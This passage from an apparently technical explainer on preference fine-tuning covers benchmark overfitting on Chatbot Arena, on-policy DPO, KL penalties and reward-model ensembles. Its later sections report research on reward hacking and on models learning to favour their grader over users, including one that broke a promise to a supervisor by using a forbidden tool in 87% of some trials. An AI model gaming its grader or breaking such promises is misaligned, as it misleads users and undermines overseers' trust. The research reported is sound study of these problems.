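Chatbot Arena also relies on new prompts and users' votes, and developers compete for a high place in its rankings. Singh and colleagues, some of whom work for Cohere, which has models on the site, tested how much a developer could gain by training on Arena data. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of examples that differed only in their share of Arena data. GPT-4o then compared each model's answers to the 500 ArenaHard prompts with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

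| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, far beyond any sampling error, while MMLU accuracy fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to Arena and do not generalise. The claim that they are specific to Arena needs more evidence. Practice at answering open-ended requests is unlikely to improve exam results, so the model may still have become better at such requests in general. Testing it on open-ended requests from another source would show whether it did. The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning rather than training on comparisons. It does show that training on data from a benchmark's source can greatly raise the benchmark score without any gain on a different kind of test.

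Singh and colleagues also found that some developers could privately test many versions of a model on the site and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Suppose 27 equally good versions each have a true win rate of 50% and receive 3,000 votes. Chance alone will make the highest-scoring one look about 1.8 percentage points better than it is.

LMArena, which runs the site, replied that the paper contained factual errors and misleading statements. According to The Decoder, it disputed that testing several versions automatically gives a developer an advantage, and said that it publishes a score only for the model the developer releases. Singh and colleagues had also criticised the site for showing the largest companies' models more often, which gives those companies more data. LMArena says in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it shows the best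 models more often, whoever made them, to improve the experience for users.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, objected that the reply about published scores missed the point, since a developer can still use private scores to choose which version to release. If the published score uses only votes cast after release, the 1.8 points gained by luck disappear, but the developer will still have chosen the version that best suits Chatbot Arena voters, who may want different things from the model's users.

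## Collecting different comparisons and limiting optimisation

A developer who finds that a gain does not carry over can change the comparisons or limit how hard training optimises for them. Some changes to training target a single cause. Tie training reduces reliance on shortcuts, AuxDPO corrects for misspecification, and pseudo-labelled answers add examples from the target domain. Collecting new comparisons of the tuned model's own outputs is a broader remedy, because it fills gaps in coverage wherever the model's outputs have shifted. Limiting optimisation keeps the model away from responses on which the learned reward is badly wrong, but does not make that reward more accurate.

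### Comparing what the model writes now

Researchers call repeated rounds of new comparisons on-policy or iterative preference training. Each round has four steps:

1. The current model writes two responses to each of a batch of prompts.
2. Annotators choose the better response in each pair.
3. The developer trains the model on the new comparisons, either with DPO or by updating a reward model and running RLHF.
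4. The tuned model becomes the current model, and the next round begins.

The earlier example, where one response in 10,000 was a convincing fabrication, shows the benefit. Pairs from the reference policy almost never contain a fabrication, but after best-of-10,000 selection 63% of outputs are fabrications, so nearly half of all new pairs would compare a fabrication with an ordinary answer. A few dozen judgements would reveal the problem, provided the annotators can recognise a fabrication.

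### Why each round makes the next more informative

Kim and colleagues analyse the DPO version of this loop for a policy controlled by a weighted sum of features. Let $r$ be the distance between the current weights and the ideal ones. The coverage constant $C(r)$ is the largest factor by which the ideal policy's responses can vary more, in some combination of features, than those of a policy at distance $r$. Leaving out constants and the number of features, $n$ comparisons of the current policy's responses reduce the distance to about

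$$r_{\text{new}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{C(r)}{n}}$$

Suppose the initial distance is 10 and $C(r)$ grows as $e^r$, as it roughly does in their worst case. $C(r)$ starts at about 22,000, so a batch of 100,000 comparisons reduces the distance to 0.47. At that distance $C(r)$ is 1.6, and a second batch of the same size reduces the distance to 0.004. If all 200,000 comparisons had come from the initial policy, the distance would still be 0.33, and reaching 0.004 would have taken more than a billion comparisons.

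In general, the loop needs on the order of $C\log(1/\varepsilon)$ comparisons to reach a distance of $\varepsilon$, where $C$ is the initial constant. A method that uses only the initial policy's responses needs $C/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case. Noise in the verdicts alone requires about $1/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, so the smaller figure can apply only where poor coverage raises the number of comparisons needed more than noise does.

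Each round also needs enough comparisons. With 100, the formula gives a distance of about 15 after the first round, which is worse than the starting point, so the loop makes no progress. Annotators will also almost never have a good response to choose if the initial model rarely writes one.

Kim and colleagues therefore propose choosing some of the pairs in advance, so that together they give information about every combination of features. In theory this removes the dependence on coverage, and two rounds are enough. The comparisons need to be informative, and drawing them from the current model is only one way to make them so. But the method relies on a fixed set of known features, which a real language model does not have. In their experiments with language models, on-policy DPO did better than offline DPO and kept improving with each round, whereas some existing iterative methods got worse.

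### New responses with an old reward model

Kim and colleagues assume in their analysis that the verdicts in every round follow people's true preferences. In practice, a reward model fitted to earlier comparisons often supplies the verdicts because human judgements are slow and expensive.

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared reinforcement learning, DPO-style methods and imitation on small artificial problems and public preference datasets. Sampling from the current model helped most when the reference policy was unlikely to produce the best responses. When those responses were already likely, imitating preferred responses could work just as well.

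They found this surprising because all the methods learned from the same comparisons. Their explanation is that reinforcement learning quickly concentrates probability on some of the high-scoring responses, while imitation tends to spread it across all of them. New samples can therefore make optimisation more effective without adding any information about what people prefer.

In online DPO, a reward model judges fresh pairs, so its mistakes remain and the model being fine-tuned now trains on them. He et al. show that online DPO optimises essentially the same thing as RLHF, and in their experiments the two were almost indistinguishable. The table gives some of their results for Qwen2.5-7B. The win rates are against the model before preference fine-tuning, with GPT-5.2 as judge, and the score comes from a separate reward model, Skywork-RM-V2. RLOO is a reinforcement learning method that compares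 each response with others to the same prompt.

| Method | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Skywork score, HH-RLHF | Win rate, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 84.3% | 6.6 | 69.1% |
| Online DPO | 81.7% | 7.5 | 68.9% |
| IPO | 84.5% | 8.5 | 72.8% |
| Online IPO | 83.4% | 8.9 | 74.8% |
| RLOO | 84.6% | 8.6 | 69.2% |
| GRPO | 81.6% | 8.2 | 74.2% |
| Ultra-DPO | 87.8% | 10.4 | 78.4% |

On HH-RLHF, switching DPO and IPO to online training raised the Skywork score but slightly lowered the win rate. Each figure averages only three runs, and the rise in DPO's score is smaller than the variation between its online runs. But one would expect this pattern if the two reward models shared some errors that GPT-5.2 did not. On UltraFeedback, online training improved IPO by two points and made no difference to DPO. Training on new responses labelled by a reward model therefore does not reliably improve on training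 on the original comparisons.

### Ultra-DPO

Ultra-DPO, the method in the last row, is an attempt by He and colleagues to combine the dataset's verdicts with training on the model's own outputs. At each step, the algorithm

- takes a prompt and a pair of responses from the dataset and computes the ordinary DPO loss,
- has the current model write several new responses to the same prompt,
- scores each one by its implicit reward, minus the average for the group, and
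- updates the model to lower the DPO loss and to make the new responses with above-average scores more probable.

No separate reward model is needed. Write $\beta_1$ for the constant in the DPO loss and implicit reward, $\beta_2$ for the strength of a KL penalty on the new responses, and $\lambda$ for the weight of the whole on-policy part. That part changes the model in the direction

$$\lambda(\beta_1-\beta_2)\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

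The expectation is exactly the gradient of the KL divergence from the reference policy. He et al. found that the method works best when $\beta_1$ is larger than $\beta_2$, and in that case the on-policy part rewards the model for moving away from the reference policy. This part adds no information about preferences, but further raises the probability of responses that have already become more probable, so the model moves further in whatever direction the comparisons have set.

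In their tests, Ultra-DPO beat all ten other methods on both datasets. With half of the HH-RLHF comparisons, it had a higher win rate than any of the others had with the full dataset. Its win rate on UltraFeedback was still 77.9% after correction for length, so longer answers do not explain the advantage. The same addition raised the win rate of IPO by 1.9 points and that of SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference policy, by 2.9. On held-out human comparisons, Ultra-DPO's accuracy stayed above 55% at every KL divergence they tested, unlike that of the online methods.

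The method still depends on the balance between $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. With $\beta_1$ fixed at 0.05, the KL divergence rose sharply and the win rate fell as $\beta_2$ approached zero. He et al. also warn that Ultra-DPO cannot make up for comparisons that are too sparse or unrepresentative. If the dataset favours long answers for no good reason, the on-policy part will push the model further towards long answers.

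### KL penalties and early stopping

The usual way to limit optimisation is to penalise divergence from the reference policy. With a KL penalty coefficient of $\beta = 0.1$, a KL divergence of 10 incurs a penalty of 1, so moving that far is worthwhile only if it raises the average score by more than 1.

Such a penalty can help when training has no other check on the model's own outputs. For example, Song and colleagues added one to DPO and raised the win rates of their summarisation models by four to six points.

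The evidence is less encouraging for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty while training a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size. At any given KL divergence, runs with a penalty scored higher on the proxy reward model but no better on the gold reward model, so the higher proxy scores did not reflect higher quality.

The penalty therefore had the same effect as early stopping. It determined how far along the curve of gold reward a run got, but did not raise the curve. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO also limits how far the policy moves in each update, and this seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty on the distance from the initial policy. They could not explain why.

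Early stopping is simpler. The developer saves the model at intervals, has people or a trusted judge compare each version's outputs with a baseline, and keeps the best version. In most of Rafailov and colleagues' weakly penalised DPO runs, stopping at the early peak would have given better summaries with a quarter of the computation.

The best stopping point may also be predictable. Gao and colleagues trained policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger policy gained less from training, but the gold reward of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. If this holds more widely, a developer could find the peak with a small model and use it to decide when to stop training a large one, though two sizes are weak evidence.

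Early stopping fails when the developer monitors the wrong measure. Held-out accuracy, for example, can keep rising after the win rate has peaked. Stopping early can also preserve a shortcut that longer training would have weakened, as in the earlier example with length and quality.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

Another approach is to train several reward models and combine their scores, so that a response needs high scores from more than one of them. Suppose 16 responses are equally good, and each reward model's scores have errors with a standard deviation of 1. With one reward model, the highest score is about 1.8 too high. If half of the error variance is common to all the reward models, averaging four of them reduces this overestimate to about 1.4. Averaging infinitely many would still leave about 1.25, because averaging removes only the errors that differ between models.

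*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a general version of this. As an ensemble grows, the policy trained on its average score approaches the optimal policy for the average reward. That is the policy the developer wants if the reward models are right on average, but if they share a bias, it is optimal for the biased reward.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles did better than single reward models, both for choosing among finished responses and as the reward in reinforcement learning. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs generalised better than those whose members differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. But some kinds of reward hacking persisted even with separate pretraining, because every member made similar mistakes. They had all learned from the same comparisons, so a misleading pattern in the data could affect them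 all.

A pessimistic score also makes use of how much the members disagree. One version subtracts a multiple $k$ of their standard deviation from the average:

$$\hat r_{\text{pess}}(x,y) = \text{mean}_i\, \hat r_i(x,y) - k\;\text{sd}_i\, \hat r_i(x,y)$$

Suppose three reward models give response A scores of 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, and give response B scores of 5.0, 4.0 and −1.5. B has the higher average, 2.5 compared with 2.0. With $k = 1$, A's pessimistic score is 1.9 and B's is −1.0, so A ranks higher.

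In ranking experiments by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a pessimistic rule based on a predicted range of scores, rather than an ensemble, more than halved the share of cases in which a harmful response ranked higher. They did not tune a model on these scores, so the result does not show how well pessimism works under optimisation.

Pessimism also fails to correct errors that the reward models share. If all three overrate a response by 2 because it is long, their scores match and the pessimistic score subtracts nothing.

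### When a cautious start seemed to backfire

Many developers run DPO first and reinforcement learning afterwards. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a cautious first stage is less safe, although it might seem safer because it leaves the model close to responses that the reward model knows.

One study trained Qwen3-14B with DPO on UltraFeedback at three values of $\beta$, where a higher value keeps the model closer to the reference policy. It then trained each version on GSM8K school mathematics problems, using the average score of three small reward models as the reward. To measure reward hacking, it divided the reward score and the answer accuracy by their starting values, subtracted the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and summed the positive differences over the run.

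| $\beta$ in DPO | Accumulated reward hacking |
|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 |

More conservative DPO led to more reward hacking by this measure. But the experiment used one policy model and three conditions, and the paper gives no error bars. Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation with $p < 0.05$, although three values would fall into this order by chance one time in six.

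The measure is also fragile. In the run with the lowest $\beta$, the difference fell to −3 million. The formula produces such values if the first evaluation had no correct answers, because it then divides later accuracy by almost zero. The measure excludes negative differences, so any reward hacking at those points would not count, and the low total for this run may be an artefact.

The KL penalty in the second stage also increased with $\beta$ across the three versions, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of cautious DPO training from that of a stronger penalty later.

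Sahoo and colleagues suggest that conservative DPO makes the model's responses less varied, leaving it fewer ways to genuinely improve. However, they conclude from a proof in the appendix that a higher $\beta$ makes the policy's distribution more spread out or leaves it the same, and they measured nearly identical spread in all three versions. As $\beta$ rose, the versions' responses got closer to the reward models' training data, yet the reward models disagreed about them slightly more. The result is a reason to test whether a cautious first stage makes later training safer, but weak evidence that caution does harm.

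### Whether more varied training helps

If models learn shortcuts from narrow data, an obvious remedy is more varied data. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) offer some support for this in *When Data Is the Algorithm*. They ran DPO on five public datasets with the same training settings and tested the resulting models on 14 benchmarks.

A dataset containing only code comparisons raised a Llama 8B model's score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 57.9% to 70.7%. The model's score on a set of school science questions fell from 55.0% to 45.1%, and its average over all the benchmarks hardly changed. Tülu 3's broad mixture raised that average from 50.1 to 54.0. The code comparisons did not harm a Qwen model in the same way, but it too gained more from the Tülu mixture.

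Djuhera and colleagues built a new mixture from all five datasets. It was 30% smaller than Tülu's, and training on it gave better results on key benchmarks. But they had also filtered the data for quality, partly with a reward model. In four of the datasets, that model agreed with the recorded preference in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The gain may therefore come as much from removing bad comparisons as from adding variety.

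Collecting more varied comparisons discourages a shortcut when some of them penalise it. If long answers win in the existing data, a developer can add pairs in which the short answer is better. But a model may also learn to work out what its grader rewards, and that strategy succeeds in every training environment. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that widening the training distribution is not enough to remove this strategy. A model that predicts its grader correctly earns the same reward as one that does what its developers intended, so training cannot favour the second.

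To measure this tendency, they gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what its grader and users preferred. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another, and the second on documents that reversed the two preferences. If each copy writes code in the style it was taught the grader prefers, the model gives more weight to the grader's preferences than to users'. Other versions of the test put the grader in conflict with OpenAI's leadership or European law.

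They applied the method to four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during the run, while its behaviour in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed little. The increase was clear on some evaluations and uncertain on others.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. Late in training, it broke the promise 87% of the time if, according to the documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership wanted honesty, and 9% of the time if those preferences were swapped. Early in training, the figures were 40% and 24%.

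Variety could even encourage reasoning about the grader. Suppose that this reasoning starts out 10,000 times less common than a habit that works in only one environment, and that each round of training doubles whatever earned the reward. After twenty rounds in one environment, both have doubled twenty times, so the habit is still 10,000 times more common. If the twenty rounds are instead split evenly across four environments that each reward a different habit, each habit doubles only five times, while reasoning about the grader still doubles twenty times. The reasoning then ends up about three times as common as any one of the habits.

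*Physics of RL* explores this idea with a mathematical toy model in which enough variety in the training environments can make reward-seeking dominant, however rare it is at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. It aims to identify the pressures that spread misaligned traits, so that developers can address the cause.

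In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect in Olmo 3 by comparing published versions of the model from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but did not find it. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so this does not refute the finding for o3, but it suggests that such training need not produce reward-seeking.

All of this work concerns reinforcement learning in which a grader scores the model's own outputs, not training on pairwise comparisons. In offline DPO, the model learns from a fixed dataset of responses, and no grader scores its outputs during training. RLHF is closer to what Højmark and colleagues studied, because a reward model grades every output, but their experiments do not show whether more varied comparisons would have the same effect there. For developers who use comparisons, adding variety is still a sensible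 way to counter a known shortcut such as length. It offers less protection against a model that learns to win annotators' approval by misleading them, because any comparison in which they are misled rewards that behaviour.
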